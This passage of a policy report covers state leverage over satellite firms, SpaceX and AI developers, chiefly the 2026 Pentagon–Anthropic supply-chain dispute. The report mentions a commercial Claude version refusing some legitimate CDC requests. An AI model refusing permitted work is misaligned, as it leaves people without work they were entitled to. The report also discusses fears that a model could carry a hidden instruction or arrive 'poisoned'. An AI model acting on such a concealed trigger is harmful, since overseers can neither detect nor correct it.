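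Free-speech law was the least dependable of the four conditions. It protected authors who wanted to publish, but the most favorable ruling Bernstein won did not survive as a precedent. The panel's reasoning also depended on people reading source code to learn from it, and nobody reads model weights that way. A developer that refuses to supply the military also differs from Bernstein because it wants to withhold something rather than publish it. Apple's argument about compelled speech fits that case better, but no higher court has ruled on it.

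Governments have been better at controlling companies than at controlling the spread of ideas. Crypto AG's owners could weaken its machines because customers had to trust the manufacturer, and Britain could make Apple withdraw a feature because Apple runs the service. Closed AI developers are exposed in both ways, because their customers cannot inspect the model and the developer can change it at any time.

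## Commercial satellites, from Ikonos to Starlink

A satellite company, like a closed AI developer, sells a service that it can change or withdraw at any time. In 2001 the US government wanted one such company, Space Imaging, to stop supplying all other customers. Since 2022 it has needed another, SpaceX, to continue its service.

### Licences and shutter control

The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 let American companies photograph the earth from orbit if they first got a licence. According to *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*, a report for Congress (Rowberg, 2002), a licensee had to protect national security, observe American international obligations and report significant foreign agreements. It also had to offer the government of any country it photographed the raw images at a reasonable cost.

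In 1994 a presidential directive added a power known as shutter control. The secretary of commerce could limit what a company photographed, or which pictures it distributed, for reasons of national security or foreign policy. Companies accepted this in advance as a condition of their licences, as radio station owners had accepted wartime takeover under the 1912 Act.

Space Imaging, a Colorado company, launched the Ikonos satellite in 1999. It could pick out objects less than a metre across, and two years later it was still the only commercial satellite taking such sharp pictures. Newspapers and broadcasters bought its pictures for $500 each. Many news organisations thought shutter control was an unconstitutional prior restraint, the same objection Bernstein had raised to the encryption rules. An association of broadcast news directors had promised to sue the first time the government used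 it.

### Paying for exclusive rights

The United States began bombing Afghanistan on October 7, 2001. A contract that took effect the same day gave the Pentagon's mapping agency exclusive rights to all Ikonos pictures of the region taken since September 11. Space Imaging could not sell or show them to anyone else without the Pentagon's approval.

Accounts of the price differ. AFCEA's *Commercial Imagery Aids Afghanistan Operations*, an article from a military communications association, gives more than $1.9 million, plus $20 per square kilometre delivered. UPI (2001) valued the first month at more than $1 million and reported a minimum order of 10,000 square kilometres, which comes to $200,000 at $20 per square kilometre. The contract ran for 30 days, and on November 5 the agency renewed it for another 30. The agency said it would keep the pictures from the public until at least January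 5, 2002. On either account, the government paid very little by the standards of wartime spending.

Officials said they needed the pictures for military operations. Lumpkin (2001), in *Military buys exclusive rights to commercial satellite's pictures of war zone*, pointed out that American spy satellites probably took much better ones. But Ikonos pictures were unclassified, so the Pentagon could give them to allies and aid groups without revealing what its own satellites could do. Space Imaging's chief executive said his company had started the negotiations. The two sides had been discussing a volume discount since August, and by October the agency was buying huge amounts.

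This explains why the Pentagon wanted the pictures, but not why it bought exclusive rights to them. Rowberg thinks a major reason was the risk that an enemy would use them to follow American operations. He adds that buying the rights avoided a likely court case over prior restraint and protected the company's income. Critics thought the Pentagon wanted to hide the effects of the bombing. Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism* recounts a Guardian correspondent's claim that officials decided on the purchase around October 10 and backdated it. News organisations had just tried to buy pictures of Daruta, where bombs had reportedly killed many civilians. The company's Washington representative called the deal "a solid business transaction". The contract served all these purposes, so we can't tell from its terms which mattered most.

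The purchase also left shutter control untested in court. If the government had used the power and a court had ruled against it, the government might have lost that power for good. The FBI avoided a similar risk with the San Bernardino iPhone.

Space Imaging had good reason to agree. The American industry was not yet profitable and depended on federal customers, and a shutter control order would have cost the company sales without compensation. The agency later signed a longer contract for Ikonos pictures of the whole world, worth at least $120 million over its first three years, according to SpaceNews.

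Exclusive rights were valuable because Ikonos took more detailed pictures than French, Indian and Israeli satellites did. Another American company, DigitalGlobe, launched a sharper satellite that October, but it would not supply images for months. DigitalGlobe said it was willing to sell the Pentagon all its capacity over Afghanistan too. Rowberg warned that neither purchases nor shutter control would work as well once more foreign countries had high-resolution satellites.

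### Looser rules and the war with Iran

In 2020 the Commerce Department rewrote its rules to take account of foreign competition. The current version, in eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), sorts satellites into three tiers according to who else offers similar images:

- Tier 1, where they are already available from suppliers without an American licence, such as foreign companies;
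- Tier 2, where they are available only from other American licensees;
- Tier 3, where nobody else offers them.

Only companies in Tiers 2 and 3 have to obey "limited-operations directives", which serve the same purpose as shutter control. The secretary of defense or the secretary of state decides that a restriction is necessary, and the secretary of commerce issues it. When foreign suppliers match what a satellite offers, the Commerce Department moves it into Tier 1 and can no longer restrict it this way. An order would then hide little from an enemy and would send the company's customers abroad.

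The 2026 war with Iran brought new restrictions. Planet Labs, a Californian company, first delayed its pictures of the Middle East by 96 hours and then by 14 days. On April 4 it told customers that it would withhold them indefinitely, starting with those taken on March 9. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that Planet said the government had asked every satellite imagery provider to do the same. Its American competitor Vantor also restricted access but said it was following its own policies.

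Кенер (2026) reports in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* that Planet restored access to about 250,000 of the pictures in early July. But by November the restrictions covered large parts of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, according to a New York Times report that Abdel-Ghani (2026) recounts in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*.

It is unclear how free the companies were to refuse. The trade publication SatNews (2026) called Planet's restriction a "directive", while Planet described a request. The government may only be able to make requests about a Tier 1 satellite. But this request came from the industry's main customer, and the House intelligence committee has since asked for a plan to regulate the whole industry, especially the companies that regularly supply the government. A company that refused could therefore lose contracts and face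 stricter rules. In 2001 the Pentagon paid for the same result, but reports of the 2026 restrictions mention no payment.

The restrictions did not keep the damage to American bases secret. The Washington Post documented at least 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) explains that the Post's reporters used pictures published by Iranian media and checked most of them against images from a European civilian satellite programme. Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from American companies. This does not prove the restrictions useless, because Iranian forces might have used such pictures if the companies had kept selling them. But the restrictions made it harder for journalists and aid groups to check what had happened, and they may lose the companies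 customers. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the Commerce Department's space office, pointed out that China can easily supply pictures of the same places, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

### What SpaceX refused in Ukraine

Starlink, run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, provides internet access through thousands of satellites in low orbit and small dishes on the ground. Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Musk for help. Musk replied within ten hours that the service was active. Ukrainian soldiers soon used it to talk to their commanders, fly drones and aim artillery.

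Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on Starlink coverage near Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. He told critics that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", as Fortune (2023) reported. The best-known account, in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, wrongly said that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage to stop the attack. Isaacson withdrew this after Musk denied it. According to a Washington Post correction quoted in Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military’s Access*, Musk had already disabled coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast, and the Ukrainians asked him to turn it on when they discovered this. Musk says there had never been any coverage there.

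But SpaceX does seem to have shut off service elsewhere. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters (2025) that Musk had the company cut coverage in the Kherson region and other Russian-held areas around September 30, 2022, during a Ukrainian offensive. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones lost their connections, and artillery units struggled to find targets. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result, though Ukraine later retook the town.

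SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but identified no errors. The claim that Musk gave the order comes from anonymous sources. Two named Ukrainian specialists who were in the south at the time described losing service, one for several hours and the other for several days, but they could not know the cause. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, publicly confirmed a different limit, saying the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink for certain purposes, including drone attacks.

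These requests came from Ukraine, so SpaceX's refusals do not show that it defied Washington. Some senior American officials shared Musk's fear that Ukraine's advance might provoke a Russian nuclear attack, and they may have been content to let him say no. But Ukrainian officials who called the Pentagon during the outage got little explanation, and the episode showed that one company could affect a battle without a decision by any government.

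### The Pentagon's contract and Starshield

SpaceX and Ukraine's supporters also disagreed about who should pay. In October 2022 Musk wrote that the company could not fund Starlink in Ukraine indefinitely, then said the next day that it would continue to do so. Poland bought about half of Ukraine's terminals and has paid to keep them connected. In mid-2023 the Pentagon agreed to pay for Starlink coverage in Ukraine. It did not disclose the terms, but the research firm Quilty Space puts the agreement at $537 million.

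The contract came after both the reported shutdown and the argument over money, and either could have prompted it. A paying customer has a claim to service that the recipient of a gift lacks. But the contract's terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether SpaceX may still limit where or how Ukraine uses Starlink. Ukraine has since put Starlink antennas on attack drones, and it is unclear whether SpaceX approves.

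SpaceX also announced a separate service for governments, Starshield, in December 2022. The US Space Force first bought it in September 2023, under a one-year contract worth up to $70 million, for service over existing Starlink satellites. Musk said that month that Starlink should stay a civilian network, while the US government would own Starshield and the Space Force would control it. Owning Starshield would protect the government much more than a service contract, as having custody of a model's weights would. But the government would still need someone to launch replacement satellites, and SpaceX launches far more than anyone else.

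### The 2025 review

During a public quarrel with Musk in June 2025, President Trump threatened to end the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk threatened to retire SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft, which Senator Elizabeth Warren described in a letter as the only American vessel able to carry astronauts to and from the International Space Station. He soon withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had already examined whether it counted as notice that SpaceX was ending its contract.

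On June 9 an official at the General Services Administration asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies to fill in a "scorecard" on their SpaceX contracts. *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025) reports that the scorecards listed the value of each contract and whether a competitor could do the work. The stated purpose was to find waste. Four people familiar with the order told Reuters that the administration wanted to prepare for possible retaliation against Musk. SpaceX had about $22 billion in federal contracts.

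Officials found that they could not cancel most of SpaceX's contracts, which were "critical to the Defense Department and NASA", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Aides Found Most SpaceX Contracts Were Vital* (2025). The scorecards in effect measured how much of SpaceX's value a rival could supply, which is *r* in the bargaining model. For most contracts, *r* was too low for the government to cancel.

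### Dependence on one supplier

The government's dependence on SpaceX clearly weakened Trump's threat to stop buying from it. But having no rival does not by itself protect a supplier. In 2001 Space Imaging was the only commercial source of such sharp pictures, but it had little power over the Pentagon because it needed federal money to survive. By 2025 Starlink had more than six million customers and was on course to bring in about 60 per cent of SpaceX's income. SpaceX could probably have survived losing federal business better than the government could have managed without SpaceX.

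The government also licenses rocket launches and the use of radio frequencies, so it could have threatened SpaceX's private business. But grounding the rockets or shutting down the network would have hurt the Pentagon and NASA too. An order to *keep* supplying would not have this drawback, and the more a government depends on a company, the more reason it has to issue one if the company tries to leave. Musk withdrew his threat, so it is unknown whether the government would have issued such an order. The review is therefore good evidence that dependence makes a supplier hard to punish, but it offers little evidence on whether the supplier can stop supplying.

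Governments have mostly responded to this dependence by looking for guarantees and alternatives. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, called for contractual assurances that Musk would not cut off the government. Taiwan is developing its own network, and Poland pays for several systems so that it still has service if one fails. But replacing SpaceX will take time. In July 2025, according to Reuters, SpaceX had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit, while its nearest rival, OneWeb, had about 650.

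Like SpaceX, frontier AI developers have many private customers. But the Pentagon can choose among several AI developers, so a threat to drop one is more credible than a threat to drop SpaceX, at least until the Pentagon's systems depend on a particular model. Buying exclusive rights, as the Pentagon did with Ikonos, would be much harder with AI. The Pentagon paid for pictures of one region for two months, while a frontier developer would want compensation for losing its customers everywhere.

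## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. Its model Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on classified systems until about the time of the dispute, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* In February 2026 the company refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes. The government responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from federal agencies and defence contractors, and two courts have since disagreed about whether it could do so.

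### Claude in government before 2026

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard one of the two cases in San Francisco. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history of the dispute, most of which both sides accept.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

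The Pentagon's version of Claude came with a looser usage policy than the public version. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other things. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

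The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the Pentagon and its contractors use a model for any purpose the law permits, whatever the developer's own rules. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department to put such a clause in every contract for AI services.

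Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. Neither objection had to be permanent, because Congress could update the law and models might become reliable enough as they improved. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

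### The ultimatum of February 24

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the undisputed account of an Anthropic executive who was there, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

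The first threat would have removed Claude from the Pentagon while the second would have kept it there, which Lin took as evidence that Hegseth did not really fear sabotage. The threats are not entirely contradictory, because a government can need a product and still distrust the company that makes it. But it is strange for a government to force a company to keep supplying software that it fears the company will tamper with. The threats make more sense as different ways of pressuring Anthropic to sign.

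Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which on its face covered business unrelated to defence.

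The government still needed Claude during those six months. Hegseth declared that Anthropic would continue to provide its services, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful. Trump's earlier quarrel with SpaceX had ended before it was clear whether the government would order a supplier to keep working for it. With Anthropic, he threatened to use compulsion, although the company had already offered to help.

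Agencies began to comply within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the General Services Administration removed Claude from a platform it runs for other agencies, and the Treasury and the State Department ended their use of it. NASA had two chatbots that used Claude, and FedScoop reported that it was unclear whether the agency had other models it could switch to immediately.

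Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael, whose memo had called the company an "unacceptable national security threat", sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the government's money could buy

The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $9 billion a year by the end of 2025, so the Pentagon was threatening to withdraw roughly 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Sales through contractors and to other agencies would raise that figure somewhat. But Anthropic was growing fast enough that it could replace the lost revenue within weeks, so cancelling the agreement was never likely to change Amodei's mind.

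Hegseth's second order was much more dangerous to Anthropic because it targeted the company's revenue from other customers. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". The total loss would be at least twenty times the yearly value of the agreement. Anthropic had an interest in making the loss look large, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

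Some of the damage came quickly. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing that spring, but by then Lin had suspended the measures with a preliminary injunction on March 26, so the effect of full enforcement on the company is unknown.

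### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. As Grogan noted, the agreement's limits were nearly identical to those officials had just refused to accept from Anthropic. In a staff memo that the press soon published, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his company's place.

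Google's contract, however, gives it no veto over lawful operations. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" with eight companies, including both of these.

An "any lawful use" clause can coexist with written limits, provided the limits only repeat what the law or the Pentagon's own policy already forbids. The government gives up nothing by accepting such limits, and the developer can tell its staff that it has them. Anthropic, however, wanted its two restrictions to hold even if the law changed or officials disagreed with the company about what the law permitted.

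It is unclear how freely the other developers agreed. Hegseth said on February 24 that they had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests at least some of them needed no threat. But every developer that signed after February 27 had seen what could happen to a company that refused.

### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the company had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Both statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might let someone interfere with its systems. The Pentagon had never before designated an American company as such a supplier.

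The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about foreign parts and code in military computers. It defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it, or "otherwise subvert" it. National security systems include those used for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. The law gives him no power over other agencies' purchases or contractors' unrelated business.

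The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of supply chain risk covers "any person", not only an adversary, and includes someone who may "manipulate" a product. A company has 60 days from notice of its exclusion to seek review in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

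| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, September 25, 2026 |

In court, the government soon conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, as his broadest order had done. Justice Department lawyers also said that the section 3252 designation would not stop a defence contractor from using Claude commercially, or even from using it to write software for a Pentagon system under a general licence. A legal update, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, lists these assurances. They made the designation much less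 dangerous to Anthropic than the February announcement had been, though Hegseth never withdrew the announcement.

### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that section 3252 is about covert acts, such as hidden code, and that a company which openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary in that sense.

She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Michael had warned in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access or change a copy of Claude once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. It can only train a new model to replace that copy, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before it goes into service. The government offered nothing to rebut this. By the end of March, Michael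 had stopped claiming that Anthropic could shut Claude off, and the government was arguing that a future version might arrive already "poisoned".

The Pentagon skipped most of the required steps. The record contains no discussion of less intrusive measures. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

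Lin went further and held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memo was good evidence of this, because he wrote that the risk had grown as a result of Anthropic using the negotiations for public relations and "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the measures took effect.

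The free-speech finding is more open to doubt than the rest. Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term, and he made it before Amodei's public refusal. If Anthropic had signed, it would presumably have avoided the designation, however much it had criticised the government. Lin rejected this reasoning because the government had told her that it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said. She inferred a lot from a lawyer's later argument, given that Hegseth himself had offered the company a way out. But Anthropic's refusal does not explain why the punishment was so broad. A ban that extended to the National Endowment for the Arts had little to do with how the military uses Claude, and Lin thought its purpose was to make a public example of the company.

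Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to use Claude. She wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers and to end its contracts lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had signalled in April that it leaned towards the government, when it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the Pentagon's choice of AI during a war. MeriTalk noted that the designation would keep blocking contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

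On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes it at length. The majority read "manipulate" broadly, so that a supplier's motives do not matter. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", Katsas wrote. The majority reasoned that Anthropic might train Claude in a way that denies the Pentagon a function it wants. Anthropic cannot change copies already in use, but the majority found this insufficient because the Pentagon needs new versions and cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber".

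The majority also disagreed with Lin about free speech, finding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without studying every contractor's use of Claude. It considered any error in failing to give advance notice harmless, because Anthropic had since received the Pentagon's reasons and asked for reconsideration, which Hegseth refused on June 3.

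Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She reasoned that because the definition also mentions sabotage and malicious functions, "manipulate" must likewise mean an intentionally subversive and deceptive act. In her view, Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She added that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

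Her reading seems more natural, because people who end a list of hostile acts with a general word usually mean that word to cover similar acts. The majority's reading also has few obvious limits, since every developer shapes its model through training and most have usage policies. But Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, and Katsas could fairly say that Congress meant to widen the law.

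The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. Together, the rulings allow the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but not to organise a boycott beyond it.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats. A rehearing is quite possible. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive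 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The case was still pending in mid-November.

### How strong is the Pentagon's case?

The Pentagon's lawyers made some poor arguments, but there are two good ones on its side.

One is about who decides, since the armed forces answer to elected officials and a software company does not. Anthropic accepted this in principle. But phrases such as "mass surveillance" need interpreting, and putting them in the contract gives the company a say in what they mean. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception authorized. Lin treated this as an offer to relax the restrictions. It was, but it would also require an officer to ask a company's permission during an attack, which Michael understandably called an "approval role".

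An incident in January made officials more nervous. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the contractor Palantir about Claude's part in the operation. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Still, a military that depends on one supplier might reasonably worry when that supplier asks such questions.

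All of this is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin and Anthropic both agreed it could do. It is a weaker reason for a designation. Much of the Pentagon's use of Claude was through other companies' products, however, so cancelling Anthropic's own agreement would not have ended it. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules can deal with subcontractors. The rule she cited has an exception for off-the-shelf products, which might sometimes cover Claude. But the Pentagon could also have banned Claude in its contracts with those companies, which would not have required a finding that Anthropic was a danger to the country.

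The other good argument is that a model might pass every test and still behave differently in some rare situation the testers had not thought of. No one can read through a model's weights to find a hidden instruction, and testers can only try one input after another. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

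The government conceded that this is equally true of the models that replaced Claude, but argued that the difference was trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic. A seller's intentions matter more when the buyer cannot inspect the product, and Anthropic had just told the Pentagon that it objected to some lawful uses.

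This is not very convincing as an argument about secret sabotage, because a company that planned to sabotage Claude would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet. But the concern does not depend on sabotage. Anthropic could openly train its next model to refuse certain military tasks, and the Pentagon might discover this only after it had built other systems around Claude. Something a little like this had already happened in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem, though nobody suspected bad intentions. The Pentagon can reduce this risk by testing each new version on the tasks it cares about and by keeping a second supplier ready.

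### What the penalty obtained

The Pentagon imposed the penalty but did not get the clause it wanted. The policy for military users still contained both restrictions when Lin ruled, six months after the ultimatum.

The government still wanted Anthropic's models after the designation. Five weeks later, on April 7, the company announced Mythos, its strongest model yet, and a project to use it for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access. It did not charge national security customers for its work on securing critical software. On April 17, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. Around the same time, according to news reports in the court record, the White House budget office began preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency began to deploy it.

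So one part of the Pentagon was using Anthropic's newest model while the department was arguing in court that the company was too dangerous to have in its supply chain. Lin said the government had given no evidence to explain this. The June export order interrupted the NSA's access, but by August the agency was publicly asking for every developer's models. It is unclear whether the two restrictions applied to the NSA's use of Mythos, but they would have made little difference to most of the agency's cybersecurity work.

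The bargaining model from earlier in the report fits this dispute fairly well. In February, other suppliers were willing to do nearly everything that Claude did, and the easiest course was to use them. Mythos could do things that their models could not, so the government went back to Anthropic as a customer and got what Anthropic had been willing to provide all along.

The model does not explain why the government went beyond changing suppliers. Officials may have been thinking about the next negotiation. If they had let one refusal go unpunished, other developers might have asked for restrictions of their own. Another possible reason, that the government's alternatives were worse than Hegseth suggested, is less convincing. Replacing Claude on classified networks meant removing it from one system after another, and a designation that gave the Pentagon six months to get rid of Claude did nothing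 to solve that problem.

If that was the aim, the penalty may have worked. Eight companies had signed by May, and there are no reports of another developer refusing the clause outright. Some would surely have signed anyway, so it is impossible to say how much Anthropic's example contributed.

It also hurt the government. Agencies spent the first week of March removing a tool they had been happy with, and some had no obvious replacement. Trade associations for federal contractors told Lin that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The employees matter more for the Pentagon's plans, because the Pentagon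 now relies on OpenAI and Google, and their researchers could leave or make another refusal more likely.

The Pentagon's clearest gain is the D.C. Circuit's ruling. If it stands, a secretary can exclude any supplier whose model might not do what the military wants, without showing that the supplier acted in bad faith. That power is narrower than the one Hegseth claimed in February, since it does not extend to a developer's civilian customers. Losing the defence market would hurt a company like Anthropic, but with perhaps 1 per cent of its revenue at stake in the Pentagon's own agreement, it could survive. The same loss could put a smaller developer that sells mainly to the military out of business, so such a developer would probably accept the clause without an argument.

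## The powers to compel, finance or take over a developer

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, which excluding the company from defence contracts could not do. Congress passed the Act in 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War. Hegseth had apparently dropped the threat by the end of the week, according to Lawfare, so no court has decided whether the Act can force a developer to supply a model without limits.

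### What the Act allows

The original Act had seven parts, called titles. Title II let the government requisition property. Congress let it and three other titles expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress kept Title I, on orders and allocation; Title III, on financial incentives; and Title VII, which includes powers to collect information.

Title I lets the president give defence orders priority over other orders. An agency places a "rated order", which the supplier must accept and fill before its unrated orders, unless the regulations allow it to refuse. The Pentagon regularly places rated orders, including for software, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an analysis by a law professor at the University of Minnesota. A court can order a company to comply, and wilfully disobeying a rated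 order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, but its executives would not want to risk prison.

Title I also contains an allocation power, which lets the president decide who gets particular goods, services or facilities, "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence requires. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, calls the wording the sort that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". During the Korean War the government used the allocation power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. The government has barely used the power since, though the Trump and Biden administrations used Title I to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

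Another clause limits the allocation power. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. Advanced chips would pass this test more easily than a model, because a developer can copy a model at almost no cost.

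Under Title III, the government pays companies rather than compelling them. It can make loans, guarantee them, promise to buy a company's output, or install its own equipment in a private plant. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries in October. In *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have subsidised favoured industries under an ever-wider definition of national defence. That definition could easily include power stations or secure data centres for AI. But $150 million would buy little influence over a company that has committed tens of billions of dollars to computing.

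### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, and let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. It was next due to expire on September 30, 2026. In June, Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed extending it to 2031. Congress instead extended it to December 11 in a stopgap spending act that became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. As of early December, the Act is in force, but most of it will expire within days unless Congress renews it again.

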